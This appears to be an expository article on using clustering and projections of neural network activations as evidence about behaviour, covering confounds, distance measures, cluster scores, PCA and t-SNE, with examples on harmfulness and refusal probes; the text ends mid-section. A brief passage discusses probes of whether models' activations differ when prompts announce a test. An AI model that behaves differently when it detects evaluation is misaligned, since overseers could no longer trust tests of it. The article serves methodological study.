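# Clustering and projecting a neural network's internal representations as evidence about its behaviour

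## From hidden activations to claims about behaviour

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. Users don't see these numbers, but anyone who runs the network on their own machine can record them. Since the 1980s, researchers have recorded them for many inputs, then either used an algorithm to group inputs with similar numbers (clustering) or drawn each input as a dot on a flat page (projection). They use the resulting groups as evidence about what the network has learned, how it differs from another network, or how it will behave. The method appeals to people who study the safety of language models because it seems to show whether a model separates dangerous requests from harmless ones before it answers. Such a picture can be included in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe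 enough for a stated use.

### Layers, activation vectors and closeness

A network computes in stages called layers, and each layer consists of many small units, or neurons. In a common design, neuron $j$ multiplies every number $a_k$ from the layer before by a weight $w_{jk}$, adds up the products and a constant $b_j$, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$a_j = \max(0,\; b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\,a_k)$

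Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit a set of examples. For one input, the outputs of all the neurons in one layer form a list of numbers called the activation vector, so a layer of 1,000 neurons gives 1,000 numbers. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, call each vector a representation of the input. The word is more useful for the arrangement of activation vectors over many inputs, since a single vector means little without others to compare it with.

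Researchers studying a language model have to choose which activation vectors to plot. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a separate vector for each token. A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore yields 1,600 vectors, each typically containing hundreds or thousands of numbers.

An activation vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, so two inputs can be compared by the distance between their points. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) used this distance on the last hidden layer of their image classifier, the layer just before the output. For each of several test images, they found the training images with the nearest activation vectors. The nearest images to a dog were dogs and the nearest to an elephant were elephants, in a variety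 of poses, although the pictures generally did not match pixel by pixel.

In a classifier like that one, everything after the layer depends only on the activation vector, so two inputs with identical vectors must get the same output. Two inputs with nearly identical vectors usually do too, but no fixed distance guarantees it, because a large difference in one direction may have no effect on the output while a small difference in another may change it substantially. In a language model, similar vectors are even weaker evidence of similar outputs, because later layers also use the vectors of other tokens.

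### Early uses

NETtalk was a 1980s network that learned to convert English spelling into speech sounds. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* grouped the network's hidden activations by similarity and found that the main division was between vowels and consonants, with finer groups of vowels that matched where and how the mouth forms them. The network's mistakes followed the same divisions, which tied the groups to its behaviour. The paper also found that much of the vowel structure came from the data, where it was already present in the correspondence between English letters and sounds.

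Plots of hidden layers became more common with the image classifiers of the 2010s. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) plotted the activation vectors of a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They used t-SNE, a projection designed to keep near neighbours close together. An early layer showed no grouping by meaning, but a late layer separated indoor from outdoor scenes, even in a collection of scene photographs not used in training. They concluded that the activations were "an excellent starting point for generalizing to unseen classes". The scatterplot alone was limited evidence for this, but they then tested it. Simple classifiers trained only on the activation vectors of 30 example images per category reached 86.9% accuracy on a different set of objects, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method.

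Rauber and colleagues wanted to use plots for diagnosis, whereas most plots of the period served as illustrations or as loose evidence that a network worked. In a plot of a network that read house numbers, they noticed that every digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark. This distinction is useless for reading a number, so they tested whether removing it would help by running the images through a filter that keeps only edges and training again. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points in a simple network and by 0.65 in a convolutional one, a type designed for images.

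### How the recording can create groups

A plot of activations depends on how they were recorded, including which layer they came from. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, plotted the activation vectors of a clothing classifier at sixteen depths. Up to layer 49, pictures of bags formed two widely separated clusters, one of purses with a raised strap and the other of clutches and satchels. By about layer 91 the clusters had joined, and by the end they had apparently merged. Training had rewarded the network only for answering "bag", not for identifying the type of bag. Researchers would report two kinds of bag if they plotted layer 49 but only one if they plotted layer 173, and either report would be correct for that layer.

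Clusters can appear abruptly from one layer to the next. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserted a concept into a language model's activations at one of ten positions in the prompt and recorded the activation vector of the final token. The points largely overlapped at one layer but formed ten clean clusters, one per position, at the layer just above. The same happened in all three models.

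Researchers often try many layers and report the best one, which inflates the result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) re-examined work on whether activations differ between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. The usual score measures separation at the best layer. Noël scrambled the labels so that the measurement could carry no information about testing, then chose the best layer in the same way. The resulting scores were still between 70% and 116% of the published ones, partly because of picking the maximum and partly because the prompts differed in more than their subject.

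Researchers also have to choose which token's vector to analyse. They usually take the last one, because a language model reads from left to right and only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt. In a chat model, however, the software adds formatting markers after the user's text, so the last token of the prompt is a marker. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared that position with the last token of the user's instruction, using prompts that included harmful requests the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. Accepted harmful requests lay nearer to other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but nearer to other accepted requests at the final marker. The same prompts thus grouped by harmfulness at one position and by refusal a few tokens later. A forum post on the study, *LLMs encode harmfulness and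 refusal separately*, adds that neighbouring positions did not show the harmfulness grouping.

If a model refuses every harmful prompt in the sample and accepts every harmless one, the labels "harmful" and "refused" apply to the same points. Researchers then can't tell whether the clusters reflect harmfulness or refusal. To separate the two, they need harmful prompts that the model accepts or harmless prompts that it refuses.

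Some researchers average activations over several tokens instead of choosing one. For a set $M$ of token positions, the average activation vector is $\bar{a} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} a_t$. The result then depends on which positions $M$ includes. If one group of texts consists of curt refusals and the other of long answers, averages over the full text may differ for that reason alone. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) recommends fixing the rule for choosing tokens before any analysis, so that positions, window lengths and prompt formats cannot produce a trivial separation. The choice of layer can also depend on how the vectors are obtained. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), the layers whose word similarities best matched a model's choices in a word-association task were early to midway through the network when the word appeared in a prompt about its meaning, and later when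 the vectors were averages over many natural sentences.

### Confounded inputs and matched controls

The most serious problem with this evidence is the choice of inputs. A typical study takes harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. Different people wrote the two collections for different purposes, and the prompts differ in length, phrasing, vocabulary and layout as well as in harm. Noël measured how well such differences alone separate the harmful and harmless instructions from a well-known 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained, without any activations, scored 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Using length alone gave 0.799. Any language model's activations vary with length and vocabulary, so a plot of these prompts could well show two groups even if the model did not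 represent harm.

The remedy is a matched control, which is a second set of inputs that differs from the first only in the property in question. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activation vectors of harmful and ordinary prompts. To build the control, they had a language model replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers scored about 99% on the original prompts but only 8% to 37% on the rewritten ones, which means they marked most of the harmless sentences as harmful. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when the team also changed the phrasing of the harmless sentences, which showed that the classifiers had been responding to phrasing.

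Wang and colleagues' results undermine the inference that a model understands harm because its representations of harmful and harmless inputs are easy to separate. They do not prove that the models lack an internal distinction between the two. Training a classifier favours the easiest cue, so when phrasing is enough to separate the inputs, the classifier need not use a subtler one. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction does exist, at least at one position.

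There are other ways to match prompts. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and filtered them in rounds, each time keeping the half that a word-based classifier was least able to distinguish from harmless ones. After further checks, 13,527 remained. Noël kept the task text byte-identical and varied only the framing around it, using six framings that announced a test and six that suggested ordinary use. The results still depended heavily on the wording of the framings. Across four sizes of one model family, 21 of the 36 pairings made larger models look more sensitive to being tested and 15 made them look less so, which means that a result from one pair, however carefully matched, may not hold for others.

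Matching harmful and harmless prompts on one feature can also make them differ on another. In *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, Maruyama and Pace applied Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts to a language model at successive stages of its training. When the prompts were matched in structure, separation started near chance in the untrained model and rose with training, as it should if the model learns the distinction. When the harmless prompts were rephrased, separation was again suspiciously high early in training, because the rephrasing had given the harmful and harmless prompts different sentence forms.

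### Five claims in one glance

Take an invented case. A researcher sends 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests through a chat model, records the last token's activation vector at layer 20, and projects the vectors onto a page. The harmful requests, in red, fill the left half. The harmless ones, in blue, fill the right, and there is a clean gap between them. The caption reads "The model recognises harmful requests". A reader nods and concludes that the model will refuse such requests from the public. That reader has accepted five separate claims:

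1. The groups appear in the plot.
2. The groups exist in the full space.
3. Training produced them, and not the inputs or the architecture alone.
4. The network's output depends on them.
5. The dependence holds on new inputs.

When a plot of projected activations shows harmful and harmless requests in separate groups, it supports only a claim about the plot. The projection discards most of the dimensions and can show a gap that does not exist in the full activation space, so the separation must be measured in that space. Even if the groups are separate there, the gap may reflect prompt length, for example if the harmful requests average 12 words and the harmless ones 40. Comparing prompts matched for length would expose this. Running the prompts through the same network with random weights might also expose it, because a gap that appears there cannot come from training.

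Even if training did produce the groups, the later layers may not use them. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing the output. Steering does this by adding a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs. Zhao and colleagues steered models on harmless requests and found that both a "harmfulness" vector and a "refusal" vector could trigger refusals. They then asked the models whether the request could cause harm. The harmfulness vector changed the answer from no to yes, while the refusal vector mostly left it at no, a difference in effect that a plot of unmodified activations could not have shown.

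*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers often describe evidence of association in causal language. It also argues that if replacing an activation vector makes a model refuse, this supports a claim only about that run on that input. Extending the claim to other inputs requires an account of the mechanism that covers them.

A classifier trained on a network's activations is most likely to fail on new kinds of input. Wang and colleagues trained one on the activations of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, and it sorted held-out prompts from the two collections used in training with 99.4% accuracy. But it recognised none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different collection, and a plot would have shown those requests among the harmless prompts.

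## Clustering the activations and measuring cluster quality

Clustering algorithms group activations by how far apart they are in the full space, and most quality scores compare distances within clusters to distances between clusters. A poor choice of distance measure can therefore produce well-separated, repeatable clusters that reflect only one of the thousands of coordinates in each activation vector.

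### Euclidean and cosine distance

Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, $\|x-y\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the two vectors and measures only the angle between them:

$\cos(x,y) = \dfrac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and cosine distance is one minus this number. Many language models rescale each vector before the next computation, so direction matters more than length, which is a reason to use cosine distance. If researchers first scale every vector to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals $2(1-\cos)$, so Euclidean and cosine distance rank pairs identically.

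Without that step, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can disagree badly. Suppose two vectors each contain 100 numbers. The first number is 50 in both, and the other 99 are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared coordinate adds 2,500 to the dot product and the rest add roughly zero, while each squared length is about 2,500 + 99. The cosine is therefore about 2,500/2,599, or 0.96, which makes the vectors look nearly identical. Without the shared coordinate, it falls to about 0, give or take 0.1. The Euclidean distance is about 14 either way, because the shared value cancels in the subtraction.

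Euclidean distance fails in a different case, when one coordinate varies much more than the others. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 across inputs, it contributes about 5,000 to the average squared distance, while the other 99 coordinates together contribute 198, so 96% of the squared distance comes from that coordinate.

### Dominant dimensions in language models

Real models have coordinates like this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied four language models that use 768 numbers per token. In the final layer of one, XLNet, a single coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.77. When they deleted the coordinate that contributed most to cosine similarity in that layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones.

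They also set individual coordinates to zero while the models ran, to see how much the predictions depended on them. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on the cosine and its influence on the predictions was milder in BERT. The dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Clusters based on raw distances in those layers could therefore reflect punctuation and position, because of coordinates that barely affect the predictions.

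Newer models have more extreme values. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) defined a "massive activation" as a value above 100 that is also more than 1,000 times the median size in the same token's vector. Of the 24 recent model checkpoints they tested, 20 had at least one. The largest values ranged from the hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to nearly 700,000 in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), such values sit at a single token position and hardly change between inputs. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from the older kind of outlier, a coordinate that is large for many tokens.

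The difference matters when researchers choose which tokens to record. A spike at the first token has little direct effect on an analysis of last-token vectors, but an average over all tokens includes it. If the spike is a constant 10,000, it adds 833 to the average for a 12-token prompt and 250 for a 40-token prompt, so short and long prompts will separate along that coordinate regardless of the prompts' meaning.

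Researchers can leave a massive activation out of the distance calculation even if the network needs it. A near-constant value can act as a fixed bias while carrying almost no information about which input the network received. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites evidence that removing these values from a running model can make the model worse. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the answer, and the usual outlier formed again inside that channel.

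A few directions can also account for much of the variance in the activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with large activations at middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance at those layers. Models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds of directions.

### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts the average activation vector $\mu$ from every vector. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, $z_i = (x_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$, so that all coordinates have the same variance. Centring leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change cosines substantially. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, clustered activations from one layer of a small language model and found that the average cosine between the cluster centres was 0.36 before centring and 0.00 after.

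Centring is not enough when the dominant coordinate also varies a lot, as Timkey and van Schijndel found in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Standardising worked better, bringing the models' word similarities closer to human ratings in nearly every layer, including late layers that earlier work had judged poor.

Brzozowski and Chung object that standardising has no geometric justification in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. They regard its coordinate axes as arbitrary, so equalising the spread along them is arbitrary too. The objection is fair for a model without outlier coordinates, but it is weaker when one coordinate is a thousand times larger than the rest, because the axes then clearly matter.

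These corrections have side effects. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths and ran them through a text encoder. The average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, although the comments and authors were the same. After centring, the average still varied with length, from 0.34 at 10 words to 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150. In another dataset, centring and then rescaling to unit length reversed a real effect. Liu and Shu's remedy is to compare texts only within bands of similar length. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) adds that after standardisation in many dimensions, cosines crowd near zero, which leaves little contrast between near and far points.

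Centring or standardising the activations sometimes makes little difference. In *From Associations to Activations*, centring raised the average best fit between activations and word associations only from 0.665 to 0.691. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarity rankings in Llama 2 before and after standardising. For English, the two rankings correlated at 0.96 when the words appeared in naturally occurring sentences, but only at 0.65 when they appeared in neutral ones. Since nobody can know in advance how much the adjustment will matter, it makes sense to run the clustering with and without it and report any difference.

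### How the algorithms form groups

K-means requires the researcher to set the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It picks $k$ starting centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. This reduces the total squared distance from points to their centres, $\sum_i \min_j \|x_i-\mu_j\|^2$. *Clustering*, a guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, warns that the method suits round clusters and does badly on long or irregular ones. K-means can also settle on a poor solution, so people usually run it from several sets of starting centres or use k-means++, which spreads the starting centres out. It assigns every point to a cluster and returns $k$ clusters even when the data have no distinct groups.

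Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, which produces a tree. The researcher cuts the tree at some height to get groups. The result depends on the linkage, the rule for the distance between two clusters:

- Single linkage uses the closest pair of points. It can follow curved shapes, but a few stray points can chain two separate groups together.
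- Complete linkage uses the farthest pair, which favours compact groups.
- Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs.
- Ward linkage merges the pair that least increases the squared spread within clusters, so its assumptions resemble those of k-means.

All four place every point somewhere, although an outlier may end up as a cluster of one.

Density-based methods look for crowded regions and may leave some points unclustered. DBSCAN takes a radius and a minimum count, and a point is a core point if at least that many points lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, other points join if they are within the radius of a core point, and the rest are noise. DBSCAN uses the same radius for every cluster, so it fails if some clusters are dense and others sparse. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) describes how HDBSCAN avoids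 this by building a hierarchy over many density levels and keeping the most stable clusters. The researcher still sets a minimum cluster size, which indirectly affects the number of clusters.

Noise labels can help show whether clusters are distinct. *Study-Strategy Clusters from EdNet Logs Track Engagement, Not Mastery* (2026) sorted about 5,000 online learners into five clusters with k-means, and about 65% of them fell into one near-average cluster. HDBSCAN labelled every learner in the same data as noise. The study kept the k-means clusters, which may still be a useful summary of a continuum, but the HDBSCAN result is a reason to doubt that they are five separate kinds of learner. A density-based method can also score well because it has excluded the points that fit poorly, so a quality score means little without the share of points labelled as noise.

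### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

No algorithm can meet every reasonable demand. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered rules that take the distances between points and return a partition, which puts each point in exactly one group. He named three properties that one might want:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the partition.
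- Richness: for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between them does not change the partition.

He proved that no rule has all three. If one did, then by richness it would return a single cluster for some distances $d_1$ and several clusters for other distances $d_2$. Multiplying $d_2$ by a small enough number makes every distance smaller than its counterpart in $d_1$, and by scale invariance the rule would still return several clusters. But shrinking the distances inside the single cluster of $d_1$ can produce the same new distances, so by consistency the rule would have to return one cluster, which is a contradiction.

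The argument uses only a small part of the richness condition. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that if a scale-invariant and consistent rule returns "one cluster" for even one dataset, it can never return anything else. Such a rule is useless for deciding whether activations contain groups.

A clustering method can satisfy any two of the three properties. Single linkage violates only richness if it stops at a fixed number of clusters, only scale invariance if it stops at a fixed distance, and only consistency if it stops at a fixed fraction of the largest distance.

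Most critics reject the consistency axiom because it forbids a clustering rule from splitting a cluster, even when the distances within it shrink unevenly and leave two tight clumps. Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, therefore apply the axioms to scores instead of algorithms. Their version of consistency requires only that the change not lower the original partition's score, so another partition can then score higher. They show that several natural scores satisfy all three axioms in this form.

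*Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) keeps the focus on algorithms but lets the output be a tree, which can hold both the old cluster and the two new clumps inside it. Infinitely many methods then satisfy tree versions of the axioms. These include a form of single linkage that can merge more than two clusters at once, but not the corresponding forms of complete, average and Ward linkage. Any finite set of qualifying methods also agrees on sufficiently well-separated clusters. Kleinberg's theorem therefore gives no reason to distrust a large gap in the data, but it does mean that we can't call one flat partition correct merely because a good algorithm produced it.

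### Scoring clusters without labels

The most common score is the silhouette. In the definition given by Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, $a(i)$ is point $i$'s average distance to the other points in its cluster, and $b(i)$ is its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$s(i) = \dfrac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$

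and a point alone in its cluster scores 0. The silhouette of the whole clustering is the average over all points.

Splitting the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 in the middle gives two clusters of three. For the point 0, $a$ is 1.5 and $b$ is 11, so it scores 9.5/11, or 0.86. The point 1 scores 0.90 and the point 2 scores 0.83. By symmetry, the other cluster has the same three scores, so the average is about 0.87.

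The evenly spaced points 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have no gap between clusters, yet if they are again split in the middle, the three points on each side score 0.63, 0.67 and 0.25 from the outermost inward, averaging about 0.51. More data makes this misleading score higher, and a thousand evenly spaced points split in half score about 0.63. Splitting the six points into three pairs of neighbours gives only 0.42, so a researcher who picks the highest silhouette will report two clusters. The formula can't return "no clusters", because $b(i)$ is defined only when there are at least two.

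A good silhouette score shows that points are closer on average to their own group than to the nearest other group. It doesn't show that there is a gap between the groups or that the number of groups is right. For example, evenly spaced points on a line score well when split at the midpoint, even though no gap separates the halves. The score also doesn't measure whether the network uses the groups.

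A low silhouette is also weak evidence that clusters are absent, especially in the full space. For example, two groups of activation vectors might have 4,096 coordinates, noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and centres 20 units apart. Along the line between the centres, the groups are 20 standard deviations apart and essentially never overlap. But noise in the other directions makes a typical distance about 90.5 within a group and 92.7 between groups, so the silhouette is only about 0.02. A fixed threshold such as 0.5 would reject these groups even though it would accept the ruler.

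Other scores summarise the same trade-off between tightness and separation. For each cluster, the Davies-Bouldin index adds its spread to that of another cluster, divides by the distance between their centres, and keeps the largest result across all the other clusters. The index is the average of these largest values, and lower is better. It is 0.13 for the line with a gap and 0.44 for the even line. The Calinski-Harabasz index divides the squared spread between clusters by the squared spread within them, after adjusting for the numbers of clusters and points. Higher is better, and the line with a gap scores 150 while the even line scores 13.5. Both indices are quick to compute because they need only distances to centres, but this also makes them favour round clusters. Packt's *Evaluating the Performance of Clusters* notes that Calinski-Harabasz has no acceptable cut-off value, so it can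 only rank clusterings against each other, and that it and the silhouette are poorly suited to density-based methods.

The gap statistic compares the data with a case that has no clusters. If $W_k$ is the total squared distance from points to their centres with $k$ clusters, then

$\mathrm{Gap}(k) = E^*[\log W_k] - \log W_k$

where $E^*$ is the average over random datasets, often uniform ones covering the same range. The usual rule takes the smallest $k$ whose gap is at least that of $k+1$ minus a margin for random error. Unlike the silhouette, it can return one cluster. Its weakness is the comparison data, since real activations are correlated and lopsided in ways that a uniform box is not, and they can differ from the box without forming groups.

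Any cluster-quality score can be compared with scores from scrambled data. *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) scrambled the order of years in each city's growth record 50 times, clustered the scrambled records, and compared their silhouette scores with the score for the real records. This is better than using a fixed threshold because the scrambled data have similar dimensions and noise to the real data.

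### Scoring clusters against labels

If the inputs have labels, such as harmful and harmless, researchers can measure how well the clusters match them. To calculate purity, they assign each cluster its most common label and find the share of points whose own label matches their cluster's. Purity is easy to explain, but it can be misleadingly high. With 900 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, for example, a single cluster containing all of them has a purity of 0.9.

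The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of points instead. Let $S$ be the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a label, $A$ the number that share a cluster, $B$ the number that share a label, and $N$ the number of all pairs. Random grouping would give $E = AB/N$ shared pairs on average, and

$\mathrm{ARI} = \dfrac{S-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E}$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 when the clusters match the labels perfectly and averages 0 for random groups of the same sizes. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the cluster, divided by the average uncertainty of the clusters and the labels. It runs from 0 to 1 but does not correct for chance.

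Suppose there are three harmful and three harmless prompts. One algorithm puts two harmful prompts and one harmless prompt in one cluster, and the other three in a second. Another algorithm gives each prompt its own cluster.

| Clustering of six prompts | Purity | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mixed clusters | 0.67 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Six clusters of one | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

Neither clustering is useful, and only the adjusted Rand index (ARI) scores both near zero or below. It is the safest of the three measures when the number of clusters varies. None of the three shows which property produced the match between clusters and labels, so researchers still need matched controls.

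### Choosing the number of clusters

The simplest way to choose $k$ is the elbow method. Researchers plot the squared distance within clusters against $k$ and look for the point where adding clusters stops reducing the distance much. The curve falls whether or not the data contain groups, and people can disagree about where it bends. Picking the $k$ with the best silhouette or gap statistic is less subjective, but different criteria often lead to different values of $k$.

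*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) clustered the attention heads of two protein language models. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The elbow was at three clusters for both models, while the silhouette score was highest at three for one model and at two for the other. The paper used three for both, partly because three clusters were easier to interpret. That is a reasonable way to organise a description, but it means the ease of interpretation isn't independent evidence that three kinds of head exist.

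Stability can also suggest a different number of clusters from the silhouette score. *Decomposing Firm-Level Crisis Responses from Incomplete Market Signals* (2026) clustered 216 Chinese technology firms by how their shares behaved during the pandemic. The silhouette score was 0.296 for two clusters and 0.237 for three. With three clusters, k-means runs from different random starts agreed almost perfectly, with an average ARI of 0.95. With four, the average fell to 0.71, and the pair of runs that agreed least had an ARI of 0.38. This is good evidence against four clusters but weaker evidence for three, because restarting the algorithm on the same 216 firms doesn't test whether another sample would give the same groups.

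### Stability under resampling

To test whether the clusters depend on which inputs were sampled, researchers cluster a random subsample, often 80% of the points, and compute the ARI between the old and new clusters on the subsampled points. A low average ARI over many repetitions means that they do. The test needs no labels and works with any clustering algorithm.

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, ran a large comparison of clustering methods on ordinary data tables, with 100 repetitions per method. K-means++ and a form of spectral clustering, which groups points by their connections in a similarity graph, were the most stable on average and single linkage was the least, though the ranking changed from dataset to dataset. Different algorithms agreed only moderately, with most ARI values around 0.5, so a cluster can be stable under one method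 and absent under another.

Stable clusters can also be wrong. On a breast-cancer dataset, Gan and colleagues found moderately stable clusters, computed after projection, that did not match the known classes at all. This can happen when a cloud of points is long and featureless, because k-means with $k=2$ will cut it across the middle in nearly every subsample. A dominant dimension stretches the cloud this way, so it can make a meaningless split highly repeatable. In a round cloud, the direction of the cut would vary and the ARI would drop.

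Runs can also agree because they started from the same point. Brzozowski and Chung examined a method that describes activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a learned list. The method had a reputation for finding nearly the same list in every run, but all the runs had started from the same k-means centres, so the lists were identical before training. When Brzozowski and Chung started the runs from random points, the lists ended about 0.35 apart in cosine distance, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary method that this one was meant to improve on.

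## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP make a picture

A clustering algorithm gives each activation vector a label, while a projection gives it a position on a page. No flat layout can keep all the distances between points in thousands of dimensions, so every method distorts some of them. For example, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) note in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that eleven points can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions, but only three can on a flat page. PCA keeps as much of the spread as two directions can hold, while t-SNE and UMAP keep near neighbours together but lose most large distances.

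### PCA

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the points vary most and plots each point's position along the first two:

1. Subtract the average activation vector $\mu$ from every vector.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together.
3. Find the unit-length directions $u_k$ for which $C u_k = \lambda_k u_k$, and sort them by $\lambda_k$, the variance along each. These directions are the principal components, and they lie at right angles to each other.
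4. Plot each point at $z_{ik} = u_k \cdot (x_i-\mu)$ for $k = 1$ and $2$.
5. Report the share of variance along each plotted direction, $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$.

Take the points (18, 16), (2, 4), (7, 14) and (13, 6). Their average is (10, 10), so centring gives (8, 6), (−8, −6), (−3, 4) and (3, −4), and

$C = \begin{pmatrix} 36.5 & 18 \\ 18 & 26 \end{pmatrix}$

The first principal component is (0.8, 0.6), with variance 50, and the second is (−0.6, 0.8), with variance 12.5. Plotting only the first component keeps 80% of the variance (50/62.5). The four points land at 10, −10, 0 and 0. The last two overlap, although they are 10 units apart in the original data.

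PCA keeps at least as much variance as any other linear projection to the same number of dimensions, but its first two components may still hold very little. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs of Wikipedia text, each turned into a vector of 768 numbers by a language model. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a fuzzy cloud. In data on mouse brain cells, they held 49.1%, and the plot clearly showed the three main classes of cell. When the first two components hold little of the variance, points that overlap in the plot may separate along the third or tenth component, so it makes sense to plot several pairs of components.

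A high share of variance can mislead too. If one coordinate varies far more than all the others combined, the first component is almost exactly that coordinate, so the picture shows little else even though the share in its caption is high. Variance is also a poor guide to what the network uses.

The choice of inputs also changes the directions PCA finds. Hoyt and Owen ran PCA on a network's activations for photographs of ten classes of object, and ships, planes, cars and trucks overlapped heavily in the plot. When they computed the components from those four classes alone, the classes were easier to tell apart.

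### t-SNE

Van der Maaten and Hinton's method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, replaces distances with probabilities of being neighbours. For each point $i$, it centres a bell curve of width $\sigma_i$ on the point and computes

$p_{j|i} = \dfrac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$

This is the probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as a neighbour. Close points get high values and distant ones get almost nothing.

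The user sets the widths indirectly, through the perplexity, which is $2^{H_i}$ with $H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$. If point $i$ divides its probability equally among 30 others, its perplexity is 30, so the setting is roughly a number of neighbours. For each point, the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives the chosen perplexity. This $\sigma_i$ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, which removes much of the difference in density before the algorithm starts drawing. The algorithm then combines $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ into one value for each pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$.

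For positions $y_i$ on the page, t-SNE uses a different curve:

$q_{ij} = \dfrac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$

The change was made to deal with crowding. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the available room by 1,024 in ten dimensions but only by 4 on a page, so the page lacks room to place all the moderately distant points at the right distance. The new curve falls off slowly (it has a "heavy tail"), which lets these points move outwards. Similarity falls to 1% of its peak at a distance of 2.1 with a bell curve $\exp(-d^2)$, and at 9.9 with $1/(1+d^2)$. Much of the wide spacing in a t-SNE plot therefore comes from the formula.

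Finally, the algorithm moves the points to make the two sets of probabilities match, by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\dfrac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$

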